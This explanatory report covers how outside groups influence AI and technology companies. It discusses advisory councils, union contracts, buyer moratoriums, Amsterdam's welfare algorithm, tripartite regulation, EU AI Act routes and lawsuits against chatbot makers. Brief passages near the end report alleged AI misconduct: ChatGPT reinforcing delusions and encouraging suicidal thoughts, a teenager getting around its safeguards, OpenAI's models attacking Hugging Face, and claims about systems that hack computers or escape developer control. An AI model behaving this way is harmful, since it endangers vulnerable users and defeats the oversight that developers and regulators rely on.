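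Anthropic then trained two models, one on each set of rules. Each model criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit its rules, and then an AI grader used the same rules to choose the better answer in each pair for further training. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them as similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, disability and race. The two models expressed similar political views.

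So ordinary people's rules didn't make the model less capable. The reason bias fell is less clear. The two sets of rules differed in wording and emphasis as well as in who wrote them, so Anthropic's staff might have got the same result by writing more about accessibility. The test also can't show that the participants preferred the finished model.

The researchers had a lot of control over the result. They wrote some of the first statements for people to vote on, removed ones they considered irrelevant or hateful, and decided how much agreement a rule needed. Requiring support from both groups made the rules more widely acceptable, but it excluded the most contested questions, where the choice of who decides matters most.

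Anthropic also kept the final say over its products. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it retained its own rules for Claude and added one principle from the experiment, about respect for disability rights. The participants wrote rules and influenced a product, which most AI users never do. But Anthropic chose which of their rules to use, so in Arnstein's terms this was still consultation.

### Does advice without power do more harm than good?

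Some critics think that consultation can be worse than none. Mona Sloane and colleagues have warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses its consultations to make its decisions look legitimate. Wong notes in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that some people see Meta's Oversight Board as little more than public relations. If a legislator decides that having a board means Meta doesn't need regulating, the board may have weakened oversight even if all its rulings are sensible.

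That harm is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can observe the laws that legislators would otherwise have passed. It also depends on how a company describes its advisers. OpenAI says it remains responsible for its decisions, which doesn't mislead anyone about the council's power, but a company that called the same council "independent oversight" would deserve the criticism.

Defenders of these councils can point to better products. Doctors and psychologists probably know more than software engineers about how to tell a parent that a child may be in danger. Good advice on parental alerts is useful even if the people who gave it couldn't also block erotica. Wong also credits Meta's board with the ability to decide quickly and across borders, which a national court can't easily do.

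Companies most easily accept advice that helps them do what they already want to do. A disagreement in which the company stands to lose money or time is a harder test of an adviser's influence. Axon followed its board's advice to hold back on face recognition for several years, but it pursued Taser drones against the board's advice until most of the members resigned.

Council or board members can penalize a company by resigning, because this can embarrass it in front of its customers, staff and investors. Resigning works best when the members are well known and free to explain why they left, and when the company cares what those groups think. But members can hardly resign over every rejected recommendation, and if only the strictest critics leave, those who remain may be easier to ignore.

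Publishing their advice would let council members apply pressure without resigning. A company could give members fixed terms, let them put items on the agenda, publish their advice, and answer it in writing before deciding. Meta already does some of this, and it costs little compared with developing a new model. The company would still be free to disagree. OpenAI, for instance, could have published its council's objections to adult mode in January 2026 with its reply, rather than leaving parents to learn about them from a newspaper.

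## Workers, buyers and communities that can refuse a product

A company can ignore a council it consults. Workers, however, can refuse to use a product, buyers can refuse to pay for it, and residents can sometimes stop their city from running it, all without the developer's permission or access to the model's weights.

Refusing an AI product mostly affects the organisation that uses it, which is enough when the harm comes from using the product in a particular place. A hospital that switches off an AI scribe stops adding wrong diagnoses to its own patients' records that day, but patients at other hospitals benefit only if the maker fixes the scribe.

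A buyer's threat to leave should persuade the maker to fix a product if the sales at stake exceed the cost of the fix. Suppose a hospital pays $500,000 a year for an AI scribe and fixing a problem with it would cost $300,000. The maker has good reason to fix the problem, provided the hospital explains it and would stay once it was solved. A school district that pays a large AI developer $12 million a year has less influence over a safeguard that costs $19 million, but two such districts could make the safeguard worth paying for if both asked for it.

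### What Hollywood's writers won

The Writers Guild of America, which represents American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 (*WGA Negotiations*, 2023). The issues included pay, staffing and AI. Before the strike, the studios had answered the guild's AI proposals by offering annual meetings about new technology. Afterwards they accepted binding rules on AI.

Under these rules, AI can't count as a writer, and a studio can't treat AI-generated text as source material. Otherwise, a studio could have a chatbot write a first draft and then pay a person the lower rate for rewriting it. Studios must tell writers if material they give them contains AI-generated text, and they can't force writers to use AI tools. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted that the guild can also challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI.

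The next contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. It kept the 2023 protections and added one requirement, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*. A studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. The notice helps the guild learn about deals it might want to challenge, but doesn't give it a veto.

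The guild's other priorities in 2026 included its strained health fund, for which it won a projected $321 million in extra contributions. A union that uses its bargaining power to protect health insurance has less left for AI. Under the long contract, the guild also can't normally strike over AI again until 2030, even if the technology changes greatly before then.

If a studio breaks the rules, the guild can take the dispute to binding arbitration. The 2026 deal replaced four arbitrators on the Los Angeles panel with five new ones and named five for New York. But a writer may not be able to tell when a scene suggested by an executive came from a chatbot. The contract funds audits of residuals, the fees writers receive when a studio reuses their work, but the guild's summary mentions no audits of AI use.

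These rules bind the studios, but AI developers can still sell the same products to everyone else. Most workers would also find it hard to win similar terms, because only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union and few can stop production as effectively as writers can.

### What German works councils can block

German law gives employees some power over workplace technology, even if they don't strike. Staff at a private workplace with at least five employees can elect a works council. The employer then needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't plan to use it that way.

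If the works council and the employer can't agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision replaces their agreement, so the council can delay a system and bargain over it but may not be able to keep it out permanently. Since 2021, the law has presumed that a council needs an expert when it has to assess AI. The employer pays for the expert, which helps councils that know little about the technology.

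Suppose a private hospital in Germany wants to use an AI scribe that records how often each doctor corrects its notes. The works council could withhold its agreement until the hospital limited who could see that data. The council would have less power over fabricated diagnoses in the notes, because its right to withhold agreement protects employees from surveillance and doesn't cover the quality of patients' records.

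The right also depends on what the employer can see. In January 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The court found that the company wasn't monitoring the employees, because it couldn't see what they did in those accounts.

### Two school districts pause student AI

The largest US school districts used their power as buyers in September 2026. New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students up to eighth grade, covering nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the city's public school students (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). High schools can run a few pilot programs and teach courses about AI. The city also banned companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, in every grade (MeriTalk). Teachers can still use approved AI tools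 to plan lessons.

Los Angeles announced its own one-year moratorium the same day, for all of its roughly 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The moratorium applies to the district's devices, where software now blocks generative AI.

Parents and teachers had campaigned for both decisions. In March, New York had proposed letting individual teachers decide on most student uses of AI. After protests, schools chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", and the district paused software purchases over the summer. Mayor Zohran Mamdani put the burden of proof on AI's supporters rather than on parents. He explained the moratorium by saying that he had not seen a study showing benefits for younger students, apart from research sponsored by companies that would profit (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani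 Holds Press Conference* (2026)).

School districts may find their AI moratoriums hard to enforce. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reported that New York was withdrawing dozens of programs that use AI. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) concluded that removing AI would be very difficult because companies keep adding it to ordinary school software. Students can also use chatbots on their own devices at home.

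Neither decision is permanent. Both districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and softened their positions within months. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if they try to reverse course again. Los Angeles has also had a bad experience as a buyer. Its own AI platform, Ed, launched in March 2024 and later failed (Blume 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

A moratorium protects students from a bad product without anyone having to identify its faults. But it also excludes a carefully designed AI maths tutor, so companies cannot win back sales by improving their products. The AI Moratorium Coalition, a New York group of parents, teachers and students, complained that the city had no metrics for evaluating AI tools. If the city announced what evidence it wanted, such as an independent trial showing that students learned more, companies would have a reason to gather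 it before the moratorium ends.

### Conditions in contracts and insurance

Buyers can also attach conditions to a purchase. Amsterdam wrote standard contract clauses that require suppliers of algorithms to explain how their systems work and give the city the information it needs to check them. The European Commission later drew on these clauses when it published its own model clauses for public buyers of AI. In the United States, the city of San José helped set up a coalition of local governments that share a standard form for suppliers to describe their training data and test results.

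A contract condition can be much stronger than a voluntary commitment because the buyer can withhold payment or sue if the supplier breaks the condition. A hospital could require the maker of an AI scribe to report the tool's error rate every quarter, tell the hospital before changing the underlying model, and let outside doctors test each new version. A small hospital may be unable to get these terms from a large supplier, but a group of hospitals insisting on the same terms would have a better chance.

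Buyers don't all want the same things, though. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". If a developer changed its models to win federal contracts, other customers might think the changes made the models worse.

Insurers can make AI more expensive to use by refusing to cover the damage it causes. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI. A hospital whose policy includes such an exclusion might have to pay for some of an AI scribe's mistakes itself, which would give it a reason to demand that the maker agree to compensate it, or to choose another product.

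An exclusion that covers all generative AI has the same weakness as the school moratoriums, because it makes a safer scribe no easier to insure. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London instead offer policies that pay out if an AI tool performs worse than expected. They have to assess the tool before setting a price, so a more reliable product should cost less to insure. Insurers need good data on failures to assess and price tools well. They also care mainly about harms that lead to claims, and a wrong diagnosis that the patient never notices won't lead to one.

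### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

People subject to an AI system's decisions often have no contract to cancel. In Amsterdam, welfare applicants could object to a new algorithm, but the city decided whether to use it on them.

Amsterdam began designing an algorithm called Smart Check in 2019 to find welfare applications that needed further investigation. An investigator can demand bank records, summon an applicant to a meeting or visit their home, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped the algorithm would flag fewer people than its caseworkers did and find more real errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

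The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender and nationality, and chose a type of model that people can interpret fairly easily.

In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory. The developers removed age and some other characteristics but continued the project. Others the city consulted, including its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, had approved the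 project.

### Three ways to measure unfairness

The city first tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results, which the newsroom analysed using code and aggregate data from the city. The table compares applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

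| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first two measures but unfair to Dutch applicants on the third, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. When the share of people who need investigating differs between groups, an imperfect model generally can't be fair by all three measures. The city chose the first measure to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly.

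The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. The developers tried to correct this by giving less weight in training to past non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap almost disappeared in tests, but a gap between full-time parents and other people grew. Lighthouse Reports found no attempt to correct biases unrelated to nationality.

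### Why the city stopped

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing because Lighthouse published the underlying counts, although the city calculated them. The journalists' accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. If they did not, nobody could compare the two methods directly.

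Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, and the city council supported his decision the following April. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had recommended stopping the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

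The Participation Council had recommended this 20 months earlier. Its objections led to changes in the model, but the project stopped only when an elected official decided he couldn't defend the results. He could act quickly because the city had built Smart Check itself and had no supplier to persuade. For the same reason, the case shows little about how a commercial developer would respond.

A veto for the Participation Council in March 2022 would have prevented the faulty pilot and saved some of the money. But the city might then never have tested its caseworkers and found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Amsterdam went back to using those caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said her group had always considered the old process discriminatory. The city promised a report on human bias and has postponed it several times.

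### Votes on police surveillance

More than 20 US cities and counties have passed laws that give the public a say before police start using surveillance technology. Most of these laws require police to explain what they want to use, how they will use it and what it costs. The elected council then holds a public hearing and votes. In Oakland, California, a commission of residents reviews each proposal first.

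These laws give elected councils the power to refuse, but residents usually only advise. In 2023 San Diego's privacy board recommended rejecting a plan for cameras and licence-plate readers on streetlights, and the city council approved it anyway. Voters can also weaken the laws. In 2024 San Franciscans passed a measure that lets police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

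Police can sometimes avoid a local ban on face recognition by asking other forces to run searches for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked neighbouring forces to do this.

A city that refuses to buy a product can put pressure on the supplier when other cities share its concern. In August 2025 the state of Illinois concluded after an audit that Flock Safety, which sells AI-enabled cameras that read licence plates, had illegally given a federal border agency access to Illinois data. Flock paused its pilot programs with federal agencies, but the city of Evanston still decided to end its contract. The state's findings probably mattered more to Flock than one city's contract, but other cities were already reconsidering theirs.

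Nobody has tested these surveillance laws in a randomized experiment. The best evidence on whether communities can monitor powerful organizations comes from studies of roads in Indonesia and health clinics in Uganda.

### Auditors and villagers on Indonesian roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were about to build roads with money from a national program. A typical village received about $8,800. Its project team received the money in three instalments and had to account for its spending at an open meeting before collecting the second and third. Villagers therefore had the formal power to hold up the money. But usually only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults attended, and most of them belonged to the village elite.

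Olken randomly chose some villages and told them before construction that government auditors would definitely check their project. Elsewhere, the chance of an audit was about 4%. Separately, he had hundreds of invitations to the meetings handed out in some villages. In others, residents received both invitations and anonymous comment forms, and an official summary of the comments was read out at the meeting.

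The researchers measured theft by comparing what each village claimed to have spent with an estimate of what its road had cost. To make that estimate, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to work out how much material the builders had used, and the researchers checked local prices and asked villagers what wages they had received. The comparison allowed for the material that builders normally lose.

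The promise of an audit reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, even though many people considered the audit agency corrupt, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. The audits didn't end the theft, partly because the auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom had proof of a crime. More relatives of project officials also got jobs on the audited projects, so some officials may have switched to another way of profiting.

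The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither they nor the comment forms clearly changed total missing spending. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, but not missing materials, which made up a much larger share of the cost. Free-riding probably helps explain why. A worker who challenges stolen wages may get his own money back, while a villager who challenges stolen gravel does all the work for a slightly better road that everyone shares. Villagers seem to have known at least as much about the missing materials as about the missing wages, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference well.

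Local leaders also made the comment forms less effective. When schools distributed the forms, missing spending on the roads fell by an estimated 5 to 9 percentage points, although not all of the estimates were statistically significant. It didn't fall when neighbourhood heads distributed them. The forms they handed out came back with more favourable comments, which suggests that the heads had chosen people likely to approve of the project.

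The villagers rarely used their power over the money. They took serious action, such as demanding repayment or an outside audit, at only about 3% of meetings. The comment forms made such action more common, but not by enough to reduce theft much.

### Patients and clinics in Uganda

A study in Uganda seemed to show that ordinary people could do much better. *Power to the People* (2009), by Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson, covers 50 rural clinics. About half the staff were absent on a typical day, according to J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*. In half of the communities, chosen at random, local organisations presented report cards on the clinic. Residents and staff then met to agree on improvements, which residents would monitor.

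*Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality* reports that deaths among children under five were 33% lower in these communities, and that staff absence and waiting times also fell. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira reanalysed the data in *Power to the people?* and broadly supported the findings. But 50 clinics is a small sample for measuring child deaths.

Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, tested a program modelled closely on the first one. Their main comparison covered 187 health centres and 7,288 households in 16 districts. After 20 months, residents weren't monitoring staff any more than before, and child deaths hadn't fallen measurably. Patients were slightly more satisfied and received slightly better care, and clinics were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs.

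Raffler and colleagues suggest that better starting conditions explain much of the difference. When the first program began, about 117 of every 1,000 Ugandan children died before the age of five, compared with 59 when the second began. The second program did reduce deaths in the areas where child mortality had been highest. Residents may therefore find it easier to improve a very bad service than a mediocre one.

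Patients also couldn't easily tell whether poor care was the fault of the staff or of the government for failing to deliver drugs. Even if they knew, they had no power to discipline the staff. Local health officials did have that power, and the program improved care almost twice as much where they attended the meetings. Officials chose which meetings to attend, so their presence may not have caused the larger improvement, but the pattern fits the Indonesian evidence and the results of the pollution audits in Gujarat.

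An AI scribe poses similar problems for patients. A patient who reports an error in a letter does the work while every other patient shares the benefit, and may not know whether the scribe or the doctor made the error. If the hospital chooses which patients to ask, it may choose satisfied ones. An independent patients' group could instead survey a random sample of patients and pay a doctor to check their letters against recordings of the consultations. The hospital could agree in advance not to renew the contract if the scribe made too many serious errors.

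## How outside groups get regulators and courts to act

Unlike a hospital, a patients' group can't respond to a bad AI scribe by canceling a contract. To get the maker fined or placed under a legal order, the group has to persuade a regulator or a court. Regulators can be slow, short of staff or too friendly with the companies they supervise, which raises the question of what outside groups should be able to do when a regulator doesn't act.

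### A third player in the game

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposed "tripartism", in which a public-interest group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and be able to prosecute the company under the same law as the regulator.

The argument starts with a game between a company and its regulator, which the political scientist John Scholz had illustrated with a factory that emits sulphur. The table shows how much pollution the factory cuts each year and the company's costs, including any penalties.

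| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies in good faith | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades the rules | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

A company and its regulator both do better when the company acts in good faith and the regulator is flexible than when the company evades the rules and the regulator is strict. If they deal with each other every year, the regulator can be flexible until the company evades the rules, then strict until it stops. Evasion then saves the company $1 million in the first year but loses it $1 million in each later year that it continues.

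This strategy fails if the company wins the regulator over. Regular contact helps the two sides trust each other, but it also gives the company time to make friends at the agency or even arrange bribes. A captured regulator stays flexible whatever the company does, so the company pays only $1 million a year and its factory cuts only 50 tons.

Suppose it costs $300,000 a year in lobbying to capture the regulator. That is a bargain for the company, which saves $1 million. But if three outside groups can also see the files and prosecute, the company has to win over all four, because any one of them can take it to court. At the same price each, that costs $1.2 million, which is more than the company saves. Capture pays only if

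cost of winning over each overseer × (number of groups + 1) < saving from evasion.

If even one group refuses to be won over, the company has wasted the money it spent on the others. Ayres and Braithwaite gave Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner who founded Public Citizen, as an example of someone no sensible company would try to bribe.

Ayres and Braithwaite didn't want outside groups to attack every friendly deal between a regulator and a company. A regulator that cares about a company's costs won't order it to install redundant equipment after the company has found a better way to cut pollution. They call this "efficient capture" and think it makes society better off. A group should therefore prosecute when the company cheats and otherwise leave the deal alone.

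### Groups that sell out or fight too much

A company could capture outside groups too. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that members can replace leaders who sell out, or leave and start a rival group, as long as everyone can see what deals the leaders made.

They worry more about zealous groups. Some campaigners raise more money from a dramatic fight than from a quiet settlement. A zealous group would demand 125 tons every time, so the company would have little reason to act in good faith. Scholz's own study of workplace safety in 34 US states found that enforcement worked less well where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by counting complaints, which poor enforcement may have caused.

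Ayres and Braithwaite answer mainly that groups become zealous because regulators shut them out. A group that can't see the files doesn't know whether the company is complying, so its best choice is to demand strictness. In Scholz's table, strictness cuts 125 tons instead of 100 if the company is complying, and 75 instead of 50 if it isn't. A group with full information and a regular seat could tell whether the company was complying, and would have a lot to lose by fighting. If it prosecuted an honest company anyway, it would have to convince a judge against the evidence of both the company and the regulator.

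This is plausible for groups that want a safer version of a product. When Ayres and Braithwaite were writing, most Australian states had recently given union safety representatives similar rights, such as joining inspections and receiving the reports. But Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical. A critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Their answer also works poorly for a group that wants to stop frontier AI altogether, since no deal over safeguards would satisfy it.

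### Complaints and alerts under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives outsiders several ways to prompt an investigation but few ways to force one. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach, whether or not the breach harmed them, can complain to the market-surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale. The authority can demand documents, test the product and order the company to fix or withdraw it.

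The authority must take complaints into account, but the act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. EU data-protection law is stronger, because people can go to court if the regulator leaves their complaint unanswered for three months.

Complainants may struggle to find evidence. A rejected job applicant may suspect that a hiring tool is biased but usually sees only their own result. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) criticises the EU's AI Act for giving researchers and civil society no access to data or models, and calls on lawmakers to add such access, at least for high-risk systems.

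Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, have more access. They can obtain the documentation that the act requires for high-risk uses such as hiring. If the documentation doesn't show whether a system discriminates, they can ask the market-surveillance authority to organise a test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making these bodies request documents through that authority instead of directly from the company, which could slow them down. These powers will be of limited use until the act's main duties for high-risk systems begin.

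A campaign group can take its suspicions to an official body. Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook and found that the platform showed some of them mostly to men and others mostly to women. Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights organisation complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated. The ruling wasn't binding and rested on equality law that predates the AI Act.

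The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. A company that builds products on someone else's model has a formal right to complain to the office about the model's developer. A patients' group has no such right, but it can still write to the office.

The act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the Commission selects. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model, and require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, but it doesn't have to act. Campaigners can't issue an alert themselves, but they could send their evidence to the panel.

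### Who is allowed to sue

Few people will sue over a small loss, so some laws let one case cover many victims. In the EU, approved consumer organisations can sue a company for breaking the AI Act and ask for compensation or an order to stop. They can sue only to protect consumers, which probably excludes many of the people high-risk AI affects, such as job applicants and welfare claimants.

In a US class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

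A law can also allow only officials to sue. Latham & Watkins note that only the state's attorney general can enforce Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, which creates no private right of action (a right for private people or groups to sue). California's SB 53 works similarly, which is why the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking it but couldn't sue for the penalty. From 2028, groups in Illinois will be able to use published audit summaries to send the attorney general better-informed complaints. They will still fall short of Ayres and Braithwaite's standard, because they will have only some of the information, no part in negotiations and no power to prosecute.

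Under Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data, people can sue a company that collects their fingerprints or face scans without consent. They can recover $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case under the law. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several community groups sued Clearview AI, which had built a face-recognition database from billions of photos it found online. Under a 2022 settlement, Clearview can't sell access to that database to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

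The same law shows why businesses fear private lawsuits. The restaurant chain White Castle had workers scan their fingerprints to use its computers. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation, and the company estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. Legislators limited the damages the next year. An attorney general would probably have asked White Castle for much less, but might never have sued Clearview.

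California has used both approaches for AI. It left enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general, but its companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Among other things, the chatbot law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

| Route | Who can start it | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
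| Complaint under the EU AI Act | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | An investigation, if the authority decides to open one |
| Document request under the EU AI Act | Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | Access to documentation, and possibly a test |
| Qualified alert under the EU AI Act | The Commission's scientific panel | Testing, restriction or withdrawal of a model |
| EU collective lawsuit | Approved consumer organisations | Compensation or an order to stop |
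| California SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | The state's attorney general | Penalties |
| Illinois biometric law | Anyone whose data a company took unlawfully | Damages or an order to stop |
| California unfair competition law | Officials, or private parties that have lost money or property | An order to stop; penalties only if officials sue |

### The committees that write the details

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but doesn't say how accurate a hiring tool has to be. Technical standards are supposed to specify that. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has accepted, regulators presume that it complies with the part of the law the standard covers. A group that wants hiring tools to pass a demanding bias test therefore has to influence the standard long before there is a breach to complain about.

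A committee called JTC 21 writes most of these standards. It belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. In 2023 the Commission gave it ten topics to cover, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. National standards bodies send delegations and vote. Many of the experts work for companies that can pay for their time. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society.

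Civil society groups can join a national delegation if their country's standards body accepts them. They can also work through European organisations that represent consumers or trade unions, some of which receive EU funding for this. These organisations can propose wording, comment on drafts and object formally, but they can't vote. The work takes years, and a small charity may have nobody with both the time to take part and the knowledge to follow a debate about statistical tests.

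Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that standards bodies would in practice write many of the EU AI Act's rules, despite having little experience with fundamental rights. After the committee missed its April 2025 deadline for the standards, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip its final vote if an earlier vote had gone well. This saved time but gave outsiders fewer chances to object.

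Defenders of the process can reply that engineers know what a test can measure and that legislators would write poor test procedures. Companies may also prove compliance in other ways, and the Commission can reject a standard or write its own specifications. The public can now read more of the resulting standards too. In 2024 two nonprofits won a case at the EU's highest court, which found an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law.

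These arguments justify letting a committee decide how to measure a hiring tool's error rate for women. They give much weaker support for letting it decide how large a gap in error rates between women and men is acceptable, because that is a political choice that elected officials should make.

### The chatbot lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots with invented personalities, along with its two founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case continue and was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the companies had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They didn't disclose the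 terms.

While the case was still running, Character.AI introduced tools for parents and a separate model for teenagers, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits probably contributed, but regulators were also questioning the company, and US senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors.

In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection and put itself up for sale. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company had also struggled to earn revenue, so the lawsuits were not the only cause. Its founders had left for Google in 2024 with dozens of colleagues, in a deal that brought Character.AI $2.7 billion.

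OpenAI faces many more cases. Matthew and Maria Raine sued it in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had got around its safeguards. It launched parental controls about a month after the family sued. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind many of the complaints, from ChatGPT, though it said this was because few people still used it.

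In February 2026, a California court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product that reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of them. Five of those eight concern deaths, and three of the people who died were adults, so restrictions on teenagers would not have protected them.

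Four more people or families sued in San Francisco in October 2026. One was Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, had died. The families were still pursuing their cases there at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

State officials are using similar evidence. On 14 October, eight states separately sued OpenAI, accusing it of falsely presenting its products as safe, especially to parents. Bernard and Hendrix point out that large passages of the complaints are identical and that the states have the same lawyers. With Florida's earlier case, nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims. This gives the states several chances to win but could also leave OpenAI with conflicting orders.

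The eight states want penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Florida has asked its court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. It also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the judge hadn't ruled on Florida's request by mid-November. After Florida made the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The request may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI was also dealing with its models' attack on Hugging Face.

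### The suit to halt frontier development

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a case in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. They argue in their complaint that no other industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products".

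The nonprofits are suing under California's unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- building AI that improves itself
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
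- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or property of the general public. As evidence, they quote the companies' leaders, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

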